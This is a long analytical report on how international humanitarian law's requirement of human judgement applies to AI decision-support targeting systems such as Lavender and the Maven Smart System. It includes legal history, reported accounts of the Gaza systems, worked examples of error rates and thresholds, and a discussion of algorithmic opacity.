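# Human Judgement and Opaque Aggregated Data in Decisions to Kill in Armed Conflict

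## What the law of war requires of the person who decides to attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Most of its written rules on attacks date from 1977, when the drafters could assume that a person would look at the intelligence and decide. Armed forces now prepare many of these decisions with decision support systems, software that analyses data and advises a person but does not itself apply force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to assist war victims and promote IHL. Its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes these systems as tools that combine satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds or phone signals and present analyses, predictions and recommendations.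 Some of the recommendations concern whom or what to attack.

Suppose an officer in a headquarters looks at a screen showing a man's name, a location, a score of 87 out of 100 and a button marked "approve". The officer cannot inspect the score to see which records went into it, how old they were, or how much weight the software gave to a phone call compared with a photograph. The officer presses the button and an aircraft drops a bomb. A human being plainly made the decision, but it is much harder to say whether the officer exercised the judgement that IHL requires. The answer depends first on what that requirement is.

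### The three rules and the people they bind

Three rules govern almost every attack. Distinction permits attacks only against combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to verify the target, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel an attack that proves unlawful. All three rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and its Article 57 assigns the main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

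The Protocol's duties bind anyone who plans or decides upon an attack, whatever their rank. Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982 with a reservation that the duties bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above, but it withdrew the reservation in 2005. An officer who approves a proposed target decides upon an attack, and the staff who proposed the target have probably planned one. It is less certain that the duties bind an engineer who sets the score above which the software proposes a name, because the engineer has no particular attack in mind.

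The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. Both are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow in practice because they believe the law obliges them to. For the rules on attacks, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, relies on Rules 1, 7 and 11 to 21 of the ICRC's study of customary law. Those rules cover distinction, indiscriminate attacks, proportionality and precautions. The US government objected to the study's method in 2006 and does not accept every rule in it as drafted, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* requires distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. Israel's Supreme Court, in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, treated distinction and proportionality as customary law binding on the Israeli army. The core of the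 three rules therefore applies to both states, and the disputes are over details, such as what an attacker must do when in doubt about a person's status.

### Where the requirement of human judgement comes from

The phrase "human judgement" does not appear in the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols or any other treaty on the conduct of hostilities. Lawyers derive the requirement for human judgement from several materials that differ considerably in legal weight.

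The Protocol refers to people who "plan" and "decide", to harm that "may be expected", and to advantage "anticipated". Its article on grave breaches, the violations that states must prosecute, covers a person who launches certain attacks "in the knowledge" that they will cause excessive loss. Expecting, anticipating and knowing are things that people do, so on this reading a person must still hold the expectation, even if a computer supplies the number on which it rests.

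An obvious objection is that only people could plan or decide in 1977, so the treaty's verbs may only describe how armies then worked and may prohibit nothing. Customary law strengthens the objection somewhat. In the ICRC study, the rules on verifying targets and assessing harm bind "each party to the conflict". The treaty's phrase about those who plan or decide, which is its best textual support for requiring a human decision, therefore does not apply to states bound only by custom. The ICRC answers in its position paper that states and armed groups are abstract entities that can apply the law only through human decisions and acts. That is true, but it does not settle at what point, or how closely, a person must look.

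In its position paper, the ICRC goes further than the text of the law. It holds that the humans who plan, decide upon or execute attacks must determine whether those attacks are lawful, remain accountable for those determinations, and cannot delegate them to machine processes. This is partly because, the ICRC argues, classifying an object as a military objective or a person as a combatant takes a context-specific assessment that involves values and cannot be reduced entirely to a formula. A machine may carry out technical tasks, but a person must judge whether the target is lawful and whether the machine's contribution is good enough for the attack to comply with the law. The second judgement is the difficult one for the officer with the score. The ICRC's views carry weight with courts and governments, but the organisation cannot make law, so its position paper is not binding.

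A firmer source is what is usually called the reasonable commander standard, under which courts judge a decision to attack by what a competent commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. Its best-known precursor is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him, which they did not. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because the situation as it appeared to him could honestly support his conclusion, even if the conclusion was wrong. Later courts made the test more objective. In the 2003 case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia assessed proportionality by asking whether a reasonably well-informed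 person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The United Kingdom attached a similar statement when it ratified the Protocol in 1998.

The standard allows for honest and reasonable mistakes, but applying it requires some reasoning to examine, because a court cannot ask whether a commander made reasonable use of information that the commander did not use. The standard does not settle which information counts as available. The officer's own armed force holds the records behind the score of 87, but the officer cannot reach them. Courts developed the test for commanders who lacked information because of the enemy, distance or haste, and have rarely had occasion to apply it to commanders who lacked information because their own equipment did not show it to them. It would be odd if an armed force could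 lower the standard for its officers by buying software that shows them less.

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2019 its parties endorsed eleven guiding principles drawn up by the convention's Group of Governmental Experts. Under these principles, states must retain human responsibility because accountability cannot pass to machines. The principles also refer to "human-machine interaction". The statement that "human judgement is essential" to lawful use comes from the expert group's report of the same year, as the ICRC notes, although people often cite the principles as the place where states accepted human judgement. States, including the United States and Russia, agreed to both documents by consensus, but neither is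 binding. In 2022 seventy states went a little further, with a joint statement that human "control, judgment and involvement" are necessary in the use of weapon systems.

The second text, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive is internal policy, which the department can change. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Xiaodon Liang observes that the quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition. American diplomats have defended this vagueness in Geneva, arguing that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon, the target and the setting.

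Congress may write the phrase into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill with sections on autonomous weapons and military AI. The draft would oblige the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This demands more than the directive does, because a system can be designed to allow judgement without anyone exercising it. The committee also tried to specify what the phrase requires. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to permit human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of target selection data and logic. The record-keeping requirement comes closest to addressing the officer's problem, but the records would help the officer only if they were accessible before the strike.

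### A duty of its own, or a means of obeying the other rules

Governments and scholars who support human judgement disagree about whether it is a legal duty in its own right. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012 that distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement, so a machine may not start a lethal attack on its own, however accurate it is. The ICRC's statement that humans cannot delegate legal determinations suggests a similar view.

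Others see human judgement as one means, usually a good one, of complying with rules that are not themselves about judgement. The Pentagon's manual states that distinction and proportionality impose obligations on people, not on weapons. The ICRC concludes from the same point that a person must judge. The American conclusion is less strict, requiring people to comply but letting them use whatever tools help them do so. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two military lawyers, defended a similar view in 2013. They argued that taking the human out of the loop does not in itself make a weapon unlawful, and that the lawfulness of an attack depends on whether it meets the ordinary rules.

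The two positions differ on a hypothetical case in which an officer approves, without thinking, a target proposed by software with a better record than any human staff. The target is in fact an enemy fighter, and the bomb hurts no one else. The officer has broken the law if judgement is a separate duty, but if it is only a means, it is hard to name the rule the officer broke, unless there was some further check the officer could feasibly have made. Defenders of the second view can add that the rules exist to protect civilians, and that legally requiring human deliberation would defeat that purpose if it led to more civilian deaths. Their opponents reply that nobody can measure a machine's accuracy on a question like what harm is "excessive", because there is no correct answer to check against until a person has judged.

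For decision support, the gap between the positions is narrower than the debate suggests. The duties in Article 57 concern the attacker's conduct rather than the result. An attacker who takes reasonable care meets the duty to verify even if the attack hits the wrong house, and one who checks nothing breaches it even if the attack hits the right one. So even on the view that judgement is only a means, someone must have taken care, in this case or before it, and a court must be able to find out what they did. The ICRC, writing to the Secretary-General, warned that a person who attacks solely on a system's output, instead of weighing it with all the other information reasonably available, becomes a "human rubber stamp". A supporter of the American position could accept nearly all of that but would contest the word "solely". Commanders have long relied on radar they could not repair and on analysts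 whose sources they never met, and few lawyers regard that as unlawful in itself. The remaining disagreement is about how far a tested record can substitute for reasons the officer cannot see, and neither Article 57 nor the case law on reasonable commanders resolves it.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Much of what governments have written about human judgement concerns a different kind of machine, the autonomous weapon. The ICRC and many states define this as a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention after a person has activated it. Its sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon applies force if the reading matches a general target profile. It need not involve AI. Mines fit the definition, and so do some guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. The person who activates such a weapon does not choose,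 and probably will not know, exactly what it will strike, or when or where. That person therefore has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active.

The officer with the score, by contrast, is deciding whether to attack one named man at one place and moment, and no force follows until the officer acts. In principle, the officer can assess every fact that IHL makes relevant before attacking. This is why decision support looks like the easier case, and why the ICRC excluded it from the scope of its paper on autonomous weapons.

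Most of the rules under negotiation also leave out decision-support software. The expert group's mandate is limited to lethal autonomous weapons, and the CCW regulates weapons, but a program that ranks names on a screen is not obviously a weapon. Directive 3000.09 similarly covers functions that point out possible targets to an operator only when they are part of a weapon system, which would not naturally include desktop software at a headquarters. Another reason for the omission is that the campaign for a treaty grew out of the fear that no human would decide, and with decision support a human does. The ICRC accepts that well-designed tools of this kind may reduce civilian harm, for example by estimating likely casualties or warning forces that civilians are present.

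Because of this separation, the ICRC treats opacity differently in autonomous weapons and in decision support. Opacity means that a person who relies on an output cannot find out what produced it. In autonomous weapons, the ICRC regards it as disqualifying. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, they cannot direct it at a specific military objective, and the ICRC's position paper calls its use "tantamount to blind firing". Such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature and already unlawful, but the ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit it expressly. For decision support, the ICRC's preliminary recommendations include that developers let users understand the causal link between inputs and outputs, how much weight the underlying data carries and how current it is. The officer's screen would not meet any part of that recommendation, but no treaty rule prohibits the screen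 as such.

The law has a reason to treat decision support systems differently from autonomous weapons. A guided bomb goes where the officer sends it, so it is not an indiscriminate weapon, even if the grounds for choosing the target are obscure. The officer may fail to verify the target, but that is a defect in the particular attack and does not make the weapon unlawful. In practice, though, the difference between the two kinds of system can be small. If the officer approves every proposal within seconds, the software has in effect selected the target. The ICRC warns that a software update or a change of doctrine can turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one. It wants states to prohibit decision support systems from passing target profiles or recommendations directly to weapons that attack people without further human intervention.

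### The state of the negotiations

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva, ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a few opponents can block a mandate. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the opponents included the United States and Russia. The US delegation preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing IHL already governs the technology. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

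Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026) reported that five days of debate ended without a legally binding agreement. The parties agreed that the expert group will draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting is done whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry defended this as a significant step after more than ten years of talks. JURIST reported that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

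A separate and much newer UN process covers decision support. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect views on its opportunities and dangers. In its April 2025 submission responding to that request, the ICRC asked for binding new rules on autonomous weapons. For decision support, it asked states to start from existing IHL and to add further law, operational guidance or policy where particular uses require it.

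## How scattered data becomes a proposed target

The officer who sees the score of 87 on the screen takes part only in the last step of a long process. Lawyers and commanders have already decided which groups their forces may attack. An intelligence service has collected records on people it had no particular reason to suspect, engineers have written rules for merging those records, and another officer has set the score at which a name becomes a proposed target. Most of these people made their choices before anyone was thinking about the man on the screen.

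### Wolf's stages and the joint targeting cycle

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025) divides the process into stages because a mistake at any stage can lead to an attack on a civilian, and the law may require precautions at each. Wolf uses these stages for analysis and does not claim that armies work this way. US and NATO forces organise the same work into a six-phase joint targeting cycle.

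American doctrine in 2013 divided targeting into six phases. First, the commander sets objectives and guidance. Second, staff develop targets by researching, checking and ranking them. Third, they work out which weapons or other means would have the desired effect. Fourth, the commander decides and assigns forces. Fifth, units plan and carry out the mission, and sixth, staff assess the result. For targets that appear at short notice, the fifth phase contains a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

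| Wolf's stage | Question | Place in the joint targeting cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which people or objects, or which classes of them, does the law allow an attack on? | Guidance (phase 1) and the validation of targets (phase 2) |
| Choice of method | Will soldiers, analysts or software tell targets from everyone else? | Rules of engagement, which apply throughout |
| Choice of features | By what signs? | Target characteristics and selection standards (mainly phase 2) |
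| Classification | Does this person belong to the class of targets? | Find and fix (phase 5), or phase 2 for a list made in advance |
| Identification and location | Is the person at this place the one on the list? | Find and fix (phase 5) |

The doctrine and the framework fit badly on classification and identification. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform only has to classify him, and a team hunting a known commander only has to identify the right man, so, as Wolf notes, existing procedures do not separate the two tasks. Both are necessary when software picks suspects out of a population. The software classifies a man whom no soldier has met, and somebody must then find him and establish that the man they have found is the man in the file. Wolf places classification in the find and fix steps, but when software compiles a list in advance, classification happens earlier, during target development,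 and the unit that carries out the attack is likely to treat it as settled.

### One phone call on its way to a strike

Airwars' interactive story *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional 30-year-old, Christo, through such a process. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, made it with the AI Now Institute, a research group, to expose the weaknesses of military AI. The story therefore doesn't show how often things go wrong, but its steps resemble those in reporting on real systems. Part of the case against Christo is that he phoned members of the opposing army six times in two weeks. Before anyone looked at those calls, the military in the story had decided that members of that army were lawful targets, so it only wanted to know whether Christo was a member.

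One of the six calls begins as an entry in a phone company's log, which typically lists two numbers, a time, a duration and the mast that carried the call. An intelligence service decides to acquire such logs, often for a whole population, because it does not know in advance whose calls will matter. Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed the Israeli military's digital tools and concluded that they apparently rely on continuous surveillance of all of Gaza's residents, some of it from before the war. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) also use many sources besides phones, and their public account of their data tools (IDF, 2024) mentions satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, human sources, enemy documents and open-source information. Christo's call becomes one row in a database, with no record of what he said or why he rang.

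Software has to link the number in the row to a person. In the story, it uses the phone company's register of subscribers, which lists Christo. Other systems match faces. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, explains that a facial recognition search returns a probability that two images show the same person, not a yes or no, and that a stricter threshold avoids false matches but misses more true ones. Engineers or operators choose how good a match must be. The resulting profile has a name on it, and unless the designers made sure it also shows the uncertainty of the match, every name looks equally certain.

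Software can match data to the wrong person for ordinary reasons. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies mainly on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Sources described software that flagged residents who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. Human Rights Watch says more generally that a phone does not reliably identify a person, particularly in an emergency, when people change devices and numbers.

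Next, the call becomes part of a feature, a property that the software can count, such as "six calls to members of the opposing army". Wolf distinguishes two kinds of feature. Some are the very facts that make a person a lawful target. For example, if people are lawful targets because they carry munitions for an armed group, a sensor that can detect them doing so detects the relevant fact itself. Other features are proxies, signs that tend to go with those facts. A uniform is a proxy because a soldier is a lawful target for belonging to the armed forces, not for wearing the clothes, but in a conventional war it is reliable enough that the difference hardly matters. Calls to soldiers are a much poorer proxy, because soldiers also get calls from their mothers, landlords and old school friends.

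Weak proxies can become stronger in combination. Wolf imagines ten of them and supposes that a person who shows all ten has a 90% probability of being a target. For someone who shows nine, the probability might be 80% or 75%, depending on which is missing, and for eight it might be 70%. A feature can also lower the probability. If the group has almost no women, being female might reduce it to 0.1%.

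People choose the features at first, but may not always do so. In a 2021 book on military AI, the then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a "target machine" that would use hundreds or thousands of features and in time find new ones itself. According to +972 Magazine, the book's examples included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phone or address. The software counts a change of address but not the reason for it, so innocent explanations are lost. One of the magazine's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. Bombing also makes people move house. After a month of fighting, a habit that once helped to separate militants from their neighbours may no longer do so reliably.

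The software gives a weight to each feature, including the count of calls, and combines them into a score, which for Christo is 7 out of 10. Human Rights Watch believes, based on a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, that Lavender, or another tool built on the same technology, learns its weights by a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Developers supply the records of people they already regard as militants, the "positives", and unlabelled records of everyone else, who include civilians and some militants not yet identified. The program looks for patterns that are more common among the positives than among the rest, then ranks the unlabelled people by how closely they match those patterns.

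Statisticians routinely use this method when only one group has reliable labels, so Human Rights Watch is too harsh in objecting that the process relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork", but the method does have weaknesses that matter here. The people labelled as militants may be untypical of militants, or some may not be militants at all. The score also measures how closely a man resembles those people, so 87 can't be read as an 87% chance that he is a fighter until someone has estimated how many fighters the unlabelled population contains and tested the scores against people whose status investigators have established some other way. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, adds that such a model would probably carry over the biases of those who built it, and that there was no sign of a process for correcting it while in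 use.

This way of scoring people is more than a decade old. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly analysed phone metadata from Pakistan for patterns of travel and contact and gave high scores to suspected couriers for terrorist organisations. They think its scores were probably only one part of how the United States chose targets for drone strikes.

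Someone has to pick a threshold before a score can put anyone on a list. In Airwars' story, the military treats anyone with a score of 7 or more as a member of the opposing army, subject to an analyst's review, so Christo just qualifies. Human Rights Watch, citing press reports, states that Israeli officers set the equivalent number for Lavender. Once past the threshold, Christo has the same status as a man with a score of 10, and if only their names go to the next team, nobody there can tell which of them barely met the threshold.

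Somebody then has to find Christo, often by locating the same phone, since its position is the easiest clue to where he is. If the register was wrong, or if Christo gave the phone to his brother, the calls that raised the score and the signal that shows where to strike may both belong to another man. The location step then repeats the original mistake, although it looks like an independent check. Human Rights Watch considers neither phone mast data nor a phone's GPS data accurate enough on its own to guide a precise attack.

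In the story, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, and opens part of it before confirming the rating. Command quickly signs off and sends a surveillance drone to the site. By then the call is one of six that together form one item in an intelligence report, and the commander has only the report.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, brings sensor feeds and existing target records together on one map and connects them to the weapons that could strike the targets. Public accounts do not describe it as scoring every resident of a territory.

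The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon initiative to have software review drone video that analysts had no time to watch. By 2019, Nadibaidze and colleagues report, US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since grown. Analysts used to collect this data from unconnected systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalled that gathering data took 97% of their time and left 3% for analysis.

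Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video, putting a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Blue boxes mark places the military has put off limits, such as civilian infrastructure. A person can confirm or correct the labels. After the user selects a target, the software lists the aircraft or other weapons within reach and ranks them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this process had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

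The trade publication Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reports that, besides using live sensors, Maven finds potential targets by cross-referencing open sources with classified ones such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. The article cites Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* for its description of American planning. A commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists of places like schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff issue orders to units. Maven compresses several of these steps but still relies on the database.

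The person at the screen can catch mistakes much more easily in one kind of input than in the other. If the software labels a bus as a missile launcher, an analyst can look at the picture and disagree. If a record describes a building as military because an analyst classified it that way ten years ago, a new image of the roof may show nothing wrong, and the person would need to know the record's age to suspect a mistake. An outdated record appears to have contributed to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

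CSIS also describes language models that answer questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's model Claude supplied these functions until at least early 2026, when a contract dispute led the Pentagon to require its vendors to remove it. Defense One reports that Claude did not itself recommend targets and mostly helped coordinate Maven's other parts. Even so, an analyst who reads a summary of a thousand detections is further from the images than one who looks at the detections themselves.

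Maven's effect on speed is well documented. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. During the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS estimated that the system had roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

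There is much less evidence on accuracy. CSIS judges that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but its figures measure speed and staffing, not mistakes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of early American experiments with military AI in Somalia, reported that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI into its targeting there, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The software may not have caused the increase, since the tempo and aims of a campaign can also change.

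### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

More has come out about Lavender than about any other system that scores people, mostly from the six unnamed officers who spoke to +972 Magazine. According to them, "human target" used to mean a senior militant whom the army could kill at home, even with civilians nearby. An officer built each case by hand, checking that the man really held a senior position and finding out where he lived and when he was there. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. In Wolf's terms, this was a change at the stage of legal qualification, and it created the need for the software. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so it did not know who they were, and nobody could compile tens of thousands of files by hand.

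The sources said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The developers had trained it on known members. One source who had worked with the training team was troubled that the examples also included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. A program trained on rescue workers' phone habits will flag other people with similar habits, most of them civilians. At its peak, when the threshold was lowest, the system marked about 37,000 people as potential targets. Nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

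About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that 90% had a connection with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists. The sources said that from then on they had to treat a listing much like an order, with no duty to ask why the machine had picked someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior members, the operator's only remaining check was to confirm that the person was male, often by listening to a recording of his voice, which one officer said took 20 seconds. Because the military wings had no women, this check could reveal that the machine had listed a woman by mistake, but not that a listed man was a civilian.

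"Where's Daddy?" was one of several programs that tracked people on the lists and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The sources said the army preferred to strike there because people were easiest to find at home. For junior suspects it used unguided bombs and, for a time, a preset allowance of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per target. Relatively low-ranking officers could decide whom to track. One recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Another officer, whom the magazine calls B., said the most common mistake occurred when the intended target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, and the army bombed that person at home with his family. B. blamed Lavender for these deaths, but in Wolf's scheme they are failures of identification, and a perfect list of militants would not have prevented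 them.

The Israeli military rejects the central claims. In its reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF said it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. Its public account, last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. The IDF says an entry there cannot be the only ground for treating someone as a target. Under the rules it describes, a trained analyst must examine the case independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. The IDF says the same rules apply to Habsora, or "the Gospel", a tool that suggests buildings as targets. The account does not mention "Where's Daddy?", but Human Rights Watch confirmed that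 the Israeli military uses a tool with that function, though it could not establish how the tool works.

The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. The IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of a war, so both could be true if staff ignored the procedures. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the two accounts on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Both sides also agree that Lavender merges intelligence about individuals.

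Other points are incompatible, since analysts cannot have both examined each junior suspect independently and checked only his sex. The IDF's denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which Unit 8200's head of AI described ranking people by how closely they resembled known militants and then setting a threshold. Human Rights Watch thinks the lecture concerned either Lavender or another tool that uses the same technology. If it was another tool, the IDF could be right about Lavender, but its denial to the *Guardian* covered any system.

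The officers' accounts also differ from each other in places. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. That timing fits poorly with an approval that came two weeks into the war, and with a colleague's statement that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking programs a few weeks later. No outsider has examined the software, the lists or the sample, so the number of people who died because of a score is unknown.

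### What "90% accurate" can mean

As an invented example shows, the 90% figure is of little use for estimating how many people were on the list by mistake unless one knows what was measured.

Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. The base rate, the share of the whole population that really belongs to the group, is 2%. The software flags 90% of the fighters and only 2% of everyone else. That gives 18,000 fighters and, because there are 980,000 other people to be wrong about, 19,600 civilians. Civilians therefore make up 52% of the 37,600 people on the list. (The total is close to the number reported for Lavender only by coincidence.)

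Suppose an operator then checks that everyone listed is male. If all the fighters are men and the check removes half of the civilians, 9,800 civilians remain among 27,800 names, and 35% of the list is still wrong. The check would probably remove fewer than half, because software trained on data about male fighters will tend to pick out people who live and communicate like them, and most of those people will be men already.

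Of the people this software lists before the check, 48% are fighters. Of the figures its developer could truthfully advertise, only this one measures how likely it is that the man on an officer's screen is a fighter. The developer could also say that the software finds 90% of all fighters, or that it sorts 97.8% of the population correctly, although a program that never flagged anyone would sort 98% correctly.

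Legal writing does not always distinguish these measures. Wolf first defines the rate of false positives as the share of non-targets whom a method classifies as targets, 2% in the example. In a later illustration, the same term means the share of people classified as targets who are not targets, 52% in the example. A commander who mistook the first number for the second would badly underestimate the danger to civilians.

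The accuracy figure that +972 Magazine reported for Lavender is useful because staff drew their sample from people the system had already selected, so it measures how much of the list was correct. If the figure was right, Lavender did far better than the invented software. To find 18,000 fighters and produce a list that was 90% correct, the invented system could wrongly flag only 2,000 civilians, about one in 490. The example therefore does not estimate Lavender's errors. Sampling error is a minor concern, since a random sample of 300 would put the result within about three and a half percentage points of the true rate.

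What the checkers counted as correct matters more. The magazine reports that they looked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government and police as well as an army. If they used the term as loosely as the people who chose the training data, they could have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. It is also unknown whether they consulted evidence that Lavender had not already used. If they looked at the same phone records, they may only have confirmed that the software had processed them correctly. They apparently did not test whether the tracking programs led to the right man, either. If the list and the phone tracking are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right in only 81% of cases.

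A measured figure also holds only for the threshold used when it was measured. Wolf gives the extreme case of a combination of signs that is right 99% of the time, but only half of the real targets show every sign. An army that requires every sign misses half of the targets, and one that accepts fewer lists more civilians. The invented figures below illustrate how the software in the example might behave at a stricter and a looser setting, before any check for sex.

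| Threshold | Fighters listed | Fighters missed | Civilians listed | Civilian share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: flags 60% of fighters, 0.2% of others | 12,000 | 8,000 | 1,960 | 14% |
| Middle: flags 90% of fighters, 2% of others | 18,000 | 2,000 | 19,600 | 52% |
| Loose: flags 97% of fighters, 6% of others | 19,400 | 600 | 58,800 | 75% |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one adds about three civilians to the list for every extra fighter, and moving from the middle to the loose one adds 28 civilians for every extra fighter. These numbers depend on the assumptions, but whenever higher scores indicate a higher chance of being a fighter, the people added by lowering the threshold are less likely to be fighters than those already on the list. B. told +972 Magazine that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and that when it defined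 a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to include police officers and civil defence workers. A sample taken at a higher setting would have contained few of these people, and its 90% accuracy figure would not have applied to them.

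## What is hidden from the person who decides

An error rate describes a whole list, but the officer has to decide about one man on it, and needs to know why the software gave that man a score of 87. Four things can keep the officer from finding out. The model may be too complex for anyone to understand. A specialist may be able to understand it when the officer can't. Somebody may be keeping the answer secret. Or the merging of records may have stripped out the source, date and reliability of each item, so that the system no longer contains the answer. People call all four "opacity", which causes confusion because a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

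Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), a paper about civilian software such as spam filters and credit scoring, describes three forms of opacity in algorithms: complexity, lack of technical training and secrecy. A separate problem arises in the data when its origin is no longer known, which can ruin a decision even when the algorithm is trivial.

### Models that are hard to follow

Anyone can check a score that adds up five weighted features. With five thousand, a person can still read each term but can't hold them all in mind. A large neural network is even harder to check, because it has millions of weights or more, and most of them don't correspond to anything with a name. An engineer can print them all and still be unable to explain why one man scored 87 and his neighbour 40.

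In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) build on Burrell to distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if it can be understood, but not by its actual users, because they lack the training or because it has too many parts to go through. Even a specialist may run out of time, since a model retrained every few weeks can be obsolete before anyone finishes examining it. A system is opaque in principle if nobody, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera put virtually all models trained on large datasets in both groups. The boundary is less firm than "in principle" suggests, because one of their grounds for this kind of opacity is mathematics that nobody has worked out yet but that somebody may work out later.

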